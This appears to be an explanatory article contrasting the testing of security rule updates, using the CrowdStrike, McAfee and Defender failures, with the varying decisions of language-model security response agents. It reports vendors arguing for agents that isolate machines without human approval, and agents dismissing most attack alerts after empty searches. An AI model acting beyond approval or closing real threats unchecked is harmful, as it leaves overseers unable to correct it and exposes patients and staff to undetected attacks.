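# Testing Security Content Updates and Testing the Response Decisions of Language-Model Agents

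## What is the difference between a security update and a security agent's decision?

Endpoint security software monitors a laptop, server or other networked computer (an "endpoint"), tracking which programs start, which files they open and which other machines they contact. When the activity looks like an attack, the software records it, raises an alert or stops it. Antivirus programs were the earliest form. Large organisations now collect alerts from thousands of endpoints in a security operations centre (SOC), where analysts work out which alerts matter and how to respond.

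For most of these products' history, the judgement came either from rules that the vendor wrote in advance or from people. Vendors now also sell response agents, which are language models that use tools to investigate alerts and choose or carry out a response. An agent's decision is much harder to test than a file of rules, because a vendor can examine the file before anyone installs it, while the decision does not exist until an alert arrives.

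### What a content update contains

The simplest kind of rule is a signature, a pattern that identifies a known malicious file. It may be a distinctive run of bytes or the file's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents. Attackers get round signatures by altering their files, so products also carry behavioural rules, which describe what a program does. For example, a behavioural rule might detect a program that inserts its own code into another running program.

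New attacks appear constantly, and a vendor cannot rebuild and reinstall its whole product for each one. Instead, it sends a content update, which is a file of signatures, rules or settings that changes what the installed software looks for without changing the program code. Most people, however, use "security update" to mean a patch that replaces faulty code in Windows or a web browser.

The security company CrowdStrike published a glossary of its system's parts after one of its content updates crashed Windows computers in July 2024. Engineers first build a "template type" into the sensor, the program that runs on the endpoint. A template type is a blank form with a fixed set of fields. A form filled in to describe one behaviour is a "template instance". One such instance might detect the misuse of named pipes, the channels through which programs on the same computer exchange data. A validator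 checks the new content, and a "channel file" then carries it to customers' machines. An interpreter inside the sensor reads the instructions, and a detection engine uses them to observe, detect or block activity.

The customer's policy settings determine which of those three the engine does. Two hospitals can therefore get different results from the same file, but the difference comes from settings that somebody chose and can look up.

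A response agent differs from a security update because it puts together a new procedure for each alert. The use of AI is not enough to separate the two, since CrowdStrike's sensor also contains machine-learning models. The company ships these models with each release of the sensor and does not update them from the cloud. Because the models don't change between releases, engineers can run them against a collection of test files much as they would run a rule.

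### One alert, handled by a rule and by an agent

In a hypothetical case, an unfamiliar script starts on a hospital's file server at 2:10 on a Sunday morning. It runs under the backup account, opens several thousand patient documents and packs them into one compressed file. A contractor may have installed a new archiving job on Friday and forgotten to tell the security team, or an attacker may have stolen the account's password and be gathering records to steal. The hospital can close the resulting alert as harmless, escalate it to an analyst, or isolate the server, which cuts every network connection except the one to the security console. Isolation would interrupt a theft, but it would also prevent ward staff from opening their documents.

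Suppose the vendor has shipped a rule that isolates a machine when three conditions hold: a script starts on a server, the script is not on the approved list, and it opens more than a thousand files within a minute. All three hold here, so the server goes offline. The same thing would happen the following Sunday, and at every other hospital with the same settings. The contractor's paperwork makes no difference, because no condition refers to it. If the rule wrongly isolates a server for one archiving job of this kind, it does so for all of them, so an engineer who thought to run one on a test server could have found the error.

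With a response agent, the alert goes first to an ordinary program that surrounds the language model, as a structured record of the time, the machine, the account and the name of the script. The program puts this record in the model's input text, called a prompt, along with the vendor's standing instructions, the hospital's policy and a list of available tools. The model then generates more text. It has no direct connection to the server, so if it generates a request to search the logs, say for everything the backup account did in the past week, the program runs the search, adds the results to the prompt and calls the model again.

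*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes this design as a continuous loop of planning, acting and reflecting, with a memory that carries results from one step to the next. The loop ends when the model produces a verdict and a proposed response. The surrounding program then either sends the isolation command itself or shows the proposal to a person.

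In the hospital, the agent might search the change records first, find a ticket for a new archiving job and close the alert. Given the same alert again, it might check the network traffic first, find a connection to an unfamiliar address and isolate the server. The agent's explanation would sound reasonable in either case. Runs can differ because the software usually picks each piece of text partly at random, and because computing several customers' requests together can slightly change the model's numbers. If this leads to a different search early on, the text the model processes from then on is different too.

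The agent has an advantage over the rule because it can find the ticket. Lazer and colleagues contrast classical monitoring, which compares events with fixed thresholds and predefined rules, with agentic monitoring, which can widen an inquiry to related users and machines when the first signs warrant it. But nobody wrote down beforehand which searches the agent would make on Sunday morning, so a tester can only try a sample of alerts and see what the agent does with them.

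### Deterministic, testable, reproducible, predictable

Arguments about whether such an agent is reliable tend to run together four different properties.

A system is deterministic if it gives the same output every time for the same complete input. A behavioural rule that inspects a running program's memory is deterministic, but its complete input includes the contents of that memory, which disappear when the computer restarts. Unless the software saved a copy, nobody can reproduce the decision later.

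A decision is reproducible after the event if an investigator can obtain it again from stored records. This depends at least as much on record-keeping as on the kind of system. For example, if an automated share-trading program follows fixed formulas and logs every price it receives, its developers can rerun its decisions from the afternoon of a market crash step by step. But they could not have tested the program on that afternoon's prices before releasing it, because those prices had not yet occurred.

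A system is testable before release if checks can establish in advance, within a stated margin, how it will behave in use. The system need not be deterministic. A laboratory can roll a pair of electronic dice ten million times and confirm that each face comes up about one time in six, although the result varies from roll to roll. That frequency will also hold for the customer, because the dice work the same way in a living room. Test results for a security product don't carry over as reliably, because every hospital's network differs from the test bench and attackers try to make it differ more.

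Finally, a system is predictable on new cases if somebody who knows it can tell in advance what it will do with an input it has never processed. If the hospital gives its agent no permission to isolate servers, anyone can predict that the agent will leave the server connected tomorrow. The agent is still not deterministic, because its reports will vary in wording and even in verdict from run to run. A hash function is deterministic, since it always gives the same fingerprint for the same file, but nobody can predict the fingerprint of a new file without calculating it.

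As with the hash function, making an agent deterministic would not make its decisions easier to predict. If a vendor removed all the randomness, the hospital would get the same verdict every time it re-ran Sunday's alert, which would make the agent easier to study. But the verdict might still flip if the script had a different file name or the log lines came in another order.

Lazer and colleagues place AI systems on a scale of autonomy from level 0, a single request and response, to level 4, where a system plans, acts and learns continuously. They label level 0 deterministic and level 4 hard to audit, and argue that behaviour becomes harder to predict as autonomy rises. That trend is plausible, but the scale combines several properties into one, and the label "deterministic" overstates how predictable level 0 is. A language model that answers one question without tools can give different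 answers on different runs.

### How far agents act without approval in late 2026

Microsoft's Perception, a platform of cooperating security agents, came out of preview in November 2026, with four of its defensive "blue team" agents generally available (Kovacs, 2026, *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview*). According to Microsoft (2026), the platform's Triage Agent can now handle about 80% of the alerts in a typical queue from Defender, the company's security software, and gives a verdict with its reasoning. An Attack Investigation Agent reconstructs the attacks behind confirmed threats and recommends a response, such as containing an account or isolating a device. Both agents can start automatically, before an analyst has opened the alert. Security teams approve critical actions, so in the hospital the agents would investigate and a person would presumably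 decide whether to cut off the server.

Other products act more independently but within a narrower scope. In July 2026 Blackpoint Cyber (2026), which monitors customers' systems, announced an agent that acts on its own against threats to Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts. The company says the agent contains threats in under two minutes on average and 21 seconds at best. *Blackpoint Cyber CEO Says New AI SOC Agent Marks Next Evolution* (Fairfield, 2026) lists targets including stolen login tokens, business email compromise and "impossible travel", where one account logs in from two places too far apart for someone to have travelled between them in that time. The agent acts only when its confidence is high, and according to IT Brief New Zealand, all other cases go to human analysts. The company explains in *The Clock Is Ticking* that the model ran alongside analysts before it acted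 alone.

Blackpoint's headline figures measure speed, but a fast agent can still lock out the wrong person. Descriptions of the training data also differ. The company's own post mentions evidence from thousands of breaches, while IT Brief New Zealand reports hundreds.

BriefGlance's *Pondurance Launches Autonomous AI-Powered SOC to Slash Threat Containment Time* lists the steps that one competing service takes on an account by itself. It ends the user's sessions, revokes the tokens that let other applications into the account, and makes the user enrol again for multi-factor login. Doing this by mistake inconveniences one employee for a morning, while isolating a file server by mistake could hold up every ward in the building, which helps explain why vendors have started with accounts. Cisco's *The Architectural Reality of the Agentic SOC* (2026) is more cautious. It lets agents gather data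 and build timelines alone but requires them to consult a human before they shut down a core network interface or wipe a user's account.

Many customers are even more cautious. *Agentic SOC explained*, a page from the vendor Vectra AI, cites a 2026 survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners. Among teams using AI in their SOC, 57% had a person review every verdict, and only 30% let the AI carry out even low-risk actions automatically.

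Approval rules guard against a wrongful isolation because someone can refuse the command, but they do less to prevent a wrongful closure. If the triage agent labels the hospital's script harmless, nobody is asked to approve anything, and analysts who concentrate on confirmed threats may never look at the script.

### Two industry positions

The trade publication eSecurity Planet carried opposing articles on this in 2026, both by men with a stake in the market. In *Autonomous AI Defense*, Curt Aubley (2026), chief executive of the autonomous defence vendor Sevii, urges defenders to take AI "off the leash". He argues that attackers now move faster than people can approve responses, so software has to detect and repair without waiting for permission at each step. Microsoft's figures lend this some support. The company describes a phishing campaign that took about fourteen days a year ago, and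 comparable recent activity that took 85 minutes and grew from 10 targeted users to 3,000.

Vuksan (2026), in *Faster Isn't the Same as Right*, replies in effect that a quick verdict is of little use without good evidence. Mario Vuksan co-founded ReversingLabs, a company that sells malware and software analysis, so he too has a commercial interest. His example is the breach of 3CX, a maker of business telephone software whose signed application carried malware to its customers in 2023. He proposes four tests that an agent must pass before it may close alerts.

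Aubley and Vuksan disagree less than their titles suggest. Aubley still wants people to approve the isolation, restarting or patching of high-value systems, which would surely include a hospital's file server. Vuksan is worried about cases where the agent closes the alert and nobody investigates further. They differ on how much proof an agent should need before it may dismiss an alert without human review, and Aubley offers little on that beyond governance controls.

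More sceptical commentators would keep people closer to every action. In *Why We Can’t Let AI Take the Wheel of Cyber Defense*, Durbin (2026) argues that humans should be involved by default when an AI can act on systems, but accepts that automatic containment can help in the first seconds of an attack. Edward Wu, chief executive of the agent vendor Dropzone AI, said in an episode that ITPro produced with his company that agents are "not yet close to automating" complete remediation in complex organisations.

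When the same mistake is possible in many places, it is still unclear whether variety in agents' decisions makes errors smaller or only harder to find. Suppose that the contractor's archiving job is harmless and starts on the same night in two hundred hospitals. The faulty rule isolates two hundred servers and wards lose their documents, but hospitals call the vendor within minutes and an engineer withdraws one file. Agents in those hospitals might isolate 12 servers, wake 60 analysts and close the other 128 alerts. That is far less disruptive, but staff at each of the 12 hospitals would have little reason to suspect a fault beyond their own hospital. Now suppose that the script was an attack and the agents made the same decisions. The rule would have stopped all two hundred thefts, while the agents would have closed the alerts for 128 of them. The agents' decisions might also vary less than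 this, since all the agents may run on one model and miss the same things.

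## Can a signature or rule update be fully tested before release?

One trial run on a test server would have exposed the faulty rule in the hospital example, which suggests that a vendor could find every fault in a content update before customers receive it. The argument needs four premises:

1. The file is finite, and its contents are settled before release.
2. The interpreter that reads the file is deterministic.
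3. Every customer receives the same bytes.
4. The vendor can run one test for every input that matters.

If all four were true, a clean set of test results would prove that the update could not fail. A deterministic interpreter behaves the same way on the customer's machine as it did in testing, so each input would need only one test, and the tests would cover every input.

The file is finite, so engineers can examine all of it, but they have little time because updates are frequent. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024) reports that the company updates its channel files several times a day.

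The interpreter is also deterministic, but a faulty one may read memory it was not meant to use, and the result then depends on what that memory contains.

Customers load identical update files into differently configured sensors. In July 2024, a CrowdStrike customer could run the newest sensor version or stay one or two versions behind, and could choose its policy settings. A vendor can at least list these differences, because it created the versions and settings.

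The premise that a vendor can test every input that matters is weak, because a rule's input includes the state of the machine it runs on. That state covers all the machine's programs, files, drivers and settings, and no two of the millions of machines a vendor serves are quite alike. Dark Reading's *McAfee's Mess, SEC's Sex Problem And What SMBs Can Learn From Each* (2010) advised businesses to consider trying updates on their own testbed, but said that a thorough one would need every variant of the systems the business runs, which is impractical for most. To be as thorough, a vendor would need every variant that all its customers run.

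How much this matters depends on the fault. Some faults appear only on unusual machines, but others, including the one behind the best-known failure of a content update, appear on ordinary machines too.

### The fault in Channel File 291

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a new version of Channel File 291, which carries its rules about named pipes. The update triggered a fault that was almost five months old. It crashed more than 8.5 million Windows computers, according to The Stack's *Fuzzing and staggering CrowdStrike post mortem suggests testing lessons learned the hard way*.

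In February CrowdStrike had released version 7.11 of its sensor with a new template type, or blank form for rules. Its definition file listed 21 fields, but the sensor code that gathers data about each event and passes it to the interpreter supplied only 20 values. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that nothing compared the two numbers when engineers compiled the sensor.

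The mismatch was harmless as long as no rule used the 21st value. Each field of a rule contains either a specific pattern, such as part of a pipe's name, or a wildcard, which accepts anything, so the interpreter does not need to read the value. Every rule that CrowdStrike released for this template type before July had a wildcard in field 21.

The automated tests ran a fixed set of 12 cases on all supported versions of Windows, and the engineers who picked the data by hand put a wildcard in field 21 every time. On 5 March CrowdStrike also ran a stress test, using a rule that matched every possible value. This test could not reveal a missing value, though it was a sensible way to check whether a new kind of rule slows computers down. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) records that the company released the first rule the same day and three more in April, and that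 all four worked as expected.

One of the two rules added on 19 July had a specific pattern in field 21. Before release, CrowdStrike's validator checked the new rules against the definition, which had 21 fields, and passed them. It did not run them with the 20 values that a real sensor supplies.

On customers' machines, the interpreter loaded the file and waited for Windows to report activity on a named pipe. It then looked up the 21st entry in a list of 20. The code lacked the usual safeguard, a bounds check, which compares the requested position with the length of the list and blocks the lookup if the position is too high. The interpreter therefore treated the bytes after the list as a memory address and tried to read from it. The address was invalid. Because the sensor's driver runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, the error crashed Windows and not just the sensor.

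Engineers could have exposed these problems by loading a rule with a specific value in field 21 onto a computer with sensor 7.11, then opening a named pipe. A single test machine might not have crashed, because the crash also depended on the bytes after the list, and the code skipped the read if the address was zero. Given how many computers crashed, though, a handful of ordinary test machines would almost certainly have been enough.

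CrowdStrike has since written automated tests that put a specific value in each field of every template type. It also changed its compiler, the tool that builds the sensor, to verify the number of inputs for each template type. This check takes even fewer resources because it needs no test machine, and it confirmed that no other template type had the same mismatch. The result depends only on the definition and the sensor code, so it is valid for every customer's computer. The argument for full testability is therefore correct for faults of this kind.

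CrowdStrike did not run such a test because it already had confidence from the March stress test, the validator, and the four earlier releases. The earlier releases were weak evidence because they all used a wildcard in field 21. Once a deterministic program has handled a wildcard there, three more successes with a wildcard don't show what it will do with a specific value.

CrowdStrike also had a stricter process, which it used for new versions of the sensor but not for these files. A new version went through several kinds of automated test, then to the company's own staff, then to early adopters, and then to everyone else. Rule files had no staged rollout, though one would have confined the crashes to the first group of machines. CrowdStrike stresses that the rules are configuration data and not code. That is accurate but a poor reason for lighter testing, since the data determined which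 part of memory the interpreter read.

### Testing rules against harmless files

A rule can also run without error and still wrongly match something harmless. To look for such false positives, a vendor keeps a collection of files it knows are clean, such as the system files from each release of Windows and copies of popular programs. Before releasing new rules, it scans the collection with them. Every detection is a mistake, so no analyst has to judge the results. The test is conclusive for the files in the collection, but it offers reassurance about other files only to the extent that they resemble those in the collection.

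Testing before release can miss a false positive even on a very common file, as happened at the antivirus company McAfee in 2010. On the morning of 21 April, it released virus definition file 5958, which included a new signature for a virus called W32/Wecorl.a. The signature also matched svchost.exe, a legitimate Windows program that runs background services. According to a Microsoft alert passed on by Newton (2010) in *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file*, computers with Windows XP shut down, crashed or lost their network connection after McAfee's software quarantined the file. Krebs on Security (2010) reported that the affected version was Service Pack 3.

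McAfee estimated that the error affected less than 0.5% of its business customers. IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe* mentions outside guesses of up to 300,000 machines, and Infosecurity Magazine's *McAfee blames QA process change for faulty update* cites reports of 50,000 affected machines at one multinational.

Any reasonable collection of clean files includes svchost.exe. A McAfee vice-president, quoted in the AFP report *McAfee* (2010), blamed a recent change to the company's test environment. *Follow-up* (Jason, 2010), a customer's post on the website 404 Tech Support, reports a question session with a McAfee engineer. Another engineer had apparently altered the test environment to match a government defence customer's systems, and nobody had restored the standard set-up, which hid the problem on Service Pack 3. This account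 is second-hand, but it is consistent with the company's statement.

McAfee therefore had the right test but failed to run it properly, so the case isn't evidence that updates can't be tested. It does show that vendors also have to test their test benches. For example, an engineer could add a signature known to match svchost.exe and confirm that the bench reports the match.

McAfee promised extra tests for any update that affects critical system files, and a large list of clean system files that its cloud service would use to prevent false detections. Jason also describes a planned laboratory where customers could deposit a copy of their standard computer set-up for McAfee to test updates against. The laboratory was meant to cover programs that organisations write for themselves, which a vendor would otherwise never see.

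Such programs are the main gap in clean-file testing. A hospital's home-made rota program may exist on forty computers and nowhere else. Newly changed files are another gap, because each new version of a program has different bytes, and a program compiled this morning cannot be in a collection the vendor scanned last night. In November 2026 a developer who posts as VectorRoute described such a case in *Official route to request Defender detection review when the affected EXE remains quarantined*. Microsoft Defender had quarantined two newly compiled programs as a trojan, although an earlier build had passed a scan with the same version of Defender's signatures. The developer had found no malicious change but was careful not to call the detection a false positive.

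A vendor can't solve this by treating every unfamiliar file as harmless, because new malware is unfamiliar as well.

Microsoft's own error of 13 January 2023 involved files that are neither rare nor new. Defender's "attack surface reduction" rules restrict behaviour that attackers often rely on. One of them blocks macros, the small programs inside Office documents, from calling Windows functions directly. After an update, this rule produced false positives and deleted the matched files. Most of these were shortcuts, the small files that open programs from the Start menu and taskbar (Woodgate, 2023, *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions*). Four successive builds of the update had the fault. It affected only customers who had set the rule to block rather than to audit mode, in which the rule only records what it detects.

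Woodgate attributes the deletions to incorrect detection logic and doesn't discuss why testing missed it. Scanning stored files may not be enough to test a rule like this, because it responds to activity on a running computer and its effect depends on a setting. eWeek's *Time for the Anti-virus Business to Talk Testing* drew a similar distinction after an earlier McAfee false positive, which appeared only in the scanner that a user starts by hand. Scanning several typical Windows systems would have caught that error, but faults in the scanner that checks files as programs open them would need a different kind of test.

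### Testing combinations of settings

The Defender fault occurred only when an affected build was combined with a rule configured to block. A vendor has dozens of such conditions to consider and cannot test every combination. Combinatorial testing selects a small number of tests that together cover every combination of two conditions, or of three or more if the tester wants greater assurance.

Suppose a vendor wants to test one new rule on computers that differ in five ways, with two possibilities for each. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 different computers. There are ten ways to choose two of the five settings, and each choice has four possible combinations of values, so the vendor has 40 pairs to cover. (The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST, uses the same numbers in its own example.) Each test covers ten pairs at once, and these six tests cover all 40:

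| Test | Rule mode | Windows | Processor | Language | Disk encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | audit | 10 | Intel | English | off |
| 2 | block | 10 | Intel | German | on |
| 3 | block | 11 | Intel | English | on |
| 4 | block | 11 | Arm | English | off |
| 5 | audit | 11 | Arm | German | off |
| 6 | audit | 10 | Arm | German | on |

If the rule deletes files whenever it is in block mode on a German computer, test 2 will reveal the fault. But if the fault also requires an Arm processor, all six tests will pass, because no test combines block mode, German and Arm. The vendor would need ten tests to cover every combination of three settings.

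Going from 32 tests to six is a modest reduction, but the reduction grows quickly as settings are added. With 35 two-valued settings there are about 34 billion different computers, and eight well-chosen tests still cover every pair. NIST gives the number of tests as proportional to vᵗ log n, where n is the number of settings, v the number of values each can take, and t the number of settings in each combination. Adding settings therefore requires few extra tests, but adding values or covering larger combinations requires many more.

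The number of parameters that tests need to combine has to be determined empirically. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes studies between 1999 and 2004 which found that one or two parameters caused most software failures and progressively fewer needed three or more. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2016), in *Combinatorial Testing for Cybersecurity and Reliability*, reported that no known failure needed more than six. *Two-stage algorithms for covering array construction* (2016) reports that, in the systems NIST examined, testing all pairs would detect 70% of faults, all combinations of three 90%, and all combinations of six 100%.

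LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that pairs account for 50 to 97% of faults in other investigations, so a vendor that tests only pairs might miss very few faults or as many as half. The upper limit of about six has held up better. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) still relies on it, though it cites the earlier studies and adds no new failure counts.

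NIST derives the idea of "effectively exhaustive" testing from this. *A Survey of Constrained Combinatorial Testing* (2019) explains that if no failure involves more than a certain number of parameters, covering all combinations of that many parameters is as good as testing everything. This seems to save the premise that a vendor can test every input that matters. The method may also be fast enough for frequent updates. In an avionics project that Kuhn and colleagues describe, software generated 47,040 test cases in 75 seconds, ran and analysed them in 2.6 hours, and found every defect the engineers had planted.

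On this measure, the fault in Channel File 291 was about as simple as a fault can be. Within sensor 7.11, it depended on one parameter, whether field 21 contained a wildcard or a specific value. Trying each value of each parameter once would have found it, without testing pairs of values.

Combinatorial testing covers only the settings that somebody has listed, and nobody at CrowdStrike had listed "wildcard or specific value" for field 21. It works less well for false positives. NIST recommends keeping to fewer than about ten values per parameter. Processor type fits within that limit, but the scanned file could be any file in the world. A tester can group files into types, such as shortcuts, documents and programs, but a bad signature may match one program out of millions and no similar ones.

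Kuhn and colleagues point out that software that has worked well often begins to fail when its number of users rises sharply, because the new users bring combinations of values that have not occurred before. An endpoint product with millions of installations is exposed to many of its rare combinations within hours of an update.

### Reproducing and correcting a fault

Determinism makes a fault much easier to deal with after release, even when testing missed it. Engineers could reproduce the July 2024 crash on a test machine as often as they liked, using the faulty file, the right version of the sensor and some activity on a named pipe.

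Engineers could also isolate the cause of the crash. When Windows crashes, it can save a copy of the relevant memory, called a crash dump. CrowdStrike goes through one of these dumps step by step. The debugger, a tool for inspecting programs, showed that the company's own driver had made the bad read. One of the processor's registers held the position the code was looking up, number 20, which is the 21st entry because programmers count from zero. The list in memory contained 20 valid addresses, followed by a value that was not a valid address. The dumps from different machines varied in their details, but engineers did not need to explain each crash separately.

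One correction was then enough for every copy of the file. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty version 78 minutes after releasing it, and computers that connected after that were unaffected. The company can also keep the failing case and run it against each new version of the sensor. One pass is enough to show that a version handles that case, whereas a response agent whose decisions vary from run to run could pass once and fail the next time.

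Correcting the file did not repair the computers that had already crashed. CrowdStrike did not have about 99% of its Windows sensors back online until 29 July. In 2010 McAfee had a corrected file ready within a day, but DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* warned that administrators could not use their central console to undo the damage, because affected machines had lost their network connection. IEEE Spectrum relays an estimate that each PC needed 30 minutes of manual work. Microsoft's corrected build stopped Defender from deleting more shortcuts but did not restore the lost ones, so the company published scripts that recreated them for many of the affected programs.

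### Testing and rollout in 2026

Vendors now test rule files more like program code. After the crash, CrowdStrike began testing every new rule before release. Previously, it had relied on testing the first rule for each template type. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) describes a laboratory that tests thousands of combinations of operating system, kernel, hardware and third-party software. The company also planned to test its products in particular customers' configurations, much as McAfee had proposed in 2010.

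In a larger change, CrowdStrike no longer sends new rules to everyone at once. It sends them to successive groups of machines, or "rings", and watches for crashes, slow performance and sudden rises in detections before moving to the next ring. Customers can choose different schedules for test machines, workstations and critical systems, or keep a system on one version of the content. The sensor can also detect that a computer is crashing repeatedly and switch it to a safe mode.

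Microsoft has a similar system for Defender. Weber (2024), in *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint's Safe Deployment Practices*, distinguishes monthly software updates, which Microsoft tests for weeks, from detection updates, which may come several times a day and cannot wait that long. The detection updates go first to Microsoft's own devices, then to early-access customers and then gradually to everyone else. They also change only components that run outside the kernel, so an error is less likely to crash the computer. Running outside the kernel would not prevent a repeat of the shortcut deletions, since a rule can delete a harmless file without access to the kernel.

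Microsoft now requires competing security vendors in its partner programme to release updates gradually, use rings and monitor the results, according to *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025). In CRN's *Microsoft OS Security CVP Weston Is Working With Competitors To Improve Deployment Practices*, David Weston, a Microsoft vice-president, says that rings protect against "false assumptions" about location, hardware and other factors. Vendors have in effect accepted that their laboratory tests don't cover every input that matters, so they use a small share of real machines to supply some of the missing inputs.

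Errors still reach customers. In August 2026, a Defender update made virus scans crash around the world, according to WinFuture's *Windows Defender* (2026). Microsoft meant the update to close a security hole, so it may have changed the program rather than the rules. The following month, Defender wrongly flagged links to Google Search as malicious, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft Defender briefly decided Google Search was malware*. Such links are among the most common things on the internet and among the easiest to include in a test.

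Some customers protect themselves by delaying new definitions until other organisations have tried them. Jason heard a McAfee engineer recommend this in 2010 and wondered what would happen if everybody did it. The delay only helps if somebody else installs the update first, and customers who wait lack the newest rules in the meantime.

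## Why does the same alert lead an agent to different decisions, and how often?

A response agent may close Sunday's alert on one run and isolate the server on the next, whereas engineers could repeat the July 2024 crash at will. Some of this variation comes from randomness in how the model picks words, and the rest remains when an engineer turns that randomness off.

### Random choice between likely words

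A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each position the model calculates a score for every token it knows. The software turns these scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

Here sᵢ is the score of token i, the sum covers all the tokens, and T is a setting called the temperature. In a step called sampling, the software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities.

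Suppose the hospital's agent is about to name its first search and only two tokens have a real chance. "Change", which leads to the change records, has a score of 2, and "network", which leads to the traffic logs, has a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "change" is e² / (e² + e¹), or about 0.73. Two runs make the same choice if both pick "change" or both pick "network", which happens with probability 0.73² + 0.27², or about 0.61. Lower temperatures favour the token with the higher score:

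| Temperature | Probability of "change" | Chance that two runs agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 79% |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 98.7% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

At a temperature of 0, the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips it and always picks the token with the highest score. Engineers call this greedy decoding.

Greedy decoding (temperature 0) can make an agent solve fewer tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found that one coding model solved 31.4% of its tasks at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at 0, although another model did equally well at 0.2 and 0. Greedy decoding is also not always available. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used a temperature of 0 where possible, but reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, had to be run on their providers'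 default settings.

### Arithmetic that depends on other customers

Even at a temperature of 0, an agent often responds differently to the same input, though it should repeat itself word for word. Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab explained the main cause in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025).

Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it rounds the result, 1,234, back to 1,230, and the same happens when it adds another 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it then adds 8 to 1,230 and rounds 1,238 to 1,240. Horace He added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

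Horace He multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs language models, and got the same answer every time. A GPU divides its work among many cores, and the total would vary if it added their results in whatever order they finished. The software prevented this by fixing the order of the additions in advance. He shows that GPUs are mostly not the reason a model's answers vary, although many engineers blame them.

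The order of addition depends on how many requests the server handles together. To save time, a server groups requests from different customers into a batch. In a large batch, each core has enough work to calculate whole sums by itself. In a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software may split one long sum among several cores and then add up the partial results. This adds the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding.

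The calculation therefore lacks batch invariance, meaning that the result for one request depends on how many others the server computes with it. If the server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would give the same answers. But the hospital controls only its own request, and the batch size depends on how many requests other customers send at the same time. Those requests can shift the scores of the hospital's agent by a tiny amount, although none of the other customers' data reaches it.

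A tiny rounding difference changes which token greedy decoding picks only when the top two tokens are almost tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and". Depending on the rounding, the model picks "eggs" or "butter", then continues from that word.

Horace He measured the effect by sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at a temperature of 0. The model produced 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, they split, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the test was repeated with batch-invariant arithmetic routines, all 1,000 replies were the same.

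The replacement made the model slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short replies. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds and an improved one took 42, about 60% longer than the standard software. He had put little effort into optimising it, so the slowdown may shrink. His method gives identical results only on the same hardware and software, though *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes a system that removes the dependence on the type of GPU.

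Horace He's experiment counted different texts rather than different decisions, and two different texts can both be correct, as "Queens" and "New York City" were. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, tested whether answers change too. They ran a small reasoning model with greedy decoding while varying the batch size and the number and type of GPUs. Its accuracy varied by up to 9%, and the length of its responses by up to 9,000 tokens, because rounding differences in the first few tokens led to different lines of reasoning.

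### Inputs that change between runs

An analyst who re-runs Sunday's alert on Monday seldom gives the agent the same input. A search of the past week now covers different days, the contractor may have filed the missing ticket, and a tool that worked on Sunday may time out. Because the input has changed, even a fully deterministic agent could reach a different verdict, leaving the hospital with two decisions on the same alert.

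Search results seem to strongly influence an agent's verdict. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, replayed four days of recorded activity from a simulated company network and gave agents 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of which came from an attack. They compared five ways of organising an agent's work, using the same model for each. When their searches returned no records, agents using four of the five methods dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts.

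An empty search result may mean that nothing happened, or that the agent searched the wrong hour or misspelled an account name. On a second run, the agent may word its search slightly differently, find records and escalate. The 88% figure does not prove that empty results caused the dismissals, because attacks that leave few records may also be the hardest to recognise. The sample is also narrow, since two rules about failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts.

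The model can also change. In *Agentic Security*, Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built to test software by attacking it with permission. Halfway through the project, one component began to refuse work it had done a week earlier. Their code was the same, but the model's provider had changed its safety filter. They advise developers to request a fixed, dated version of a model and to run a standard set of checks before each job.

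Changing the language model can greatly change an agent's decisions. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, tested detectors for malicious "skills", the folders of instructions that users download for their agents. On one set of skills, Tencent's detector had an F1 score of 0.16 with one language model and 0.79 with another. F1 ranges from 0 to 1, and both missed attacks and false positives lower it.

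### Changes that should not matter

Some changes to the input, such as rewording an instruction or reordering log lines, carry no information about the attack. An agent shows context sensitivity if such a change alters its decision.

An engineer can read the vendor's isolation rule to see which details it ignores, but can't do the same with a language model, because every token in the prompt can affect the scores of the tokens that follow.

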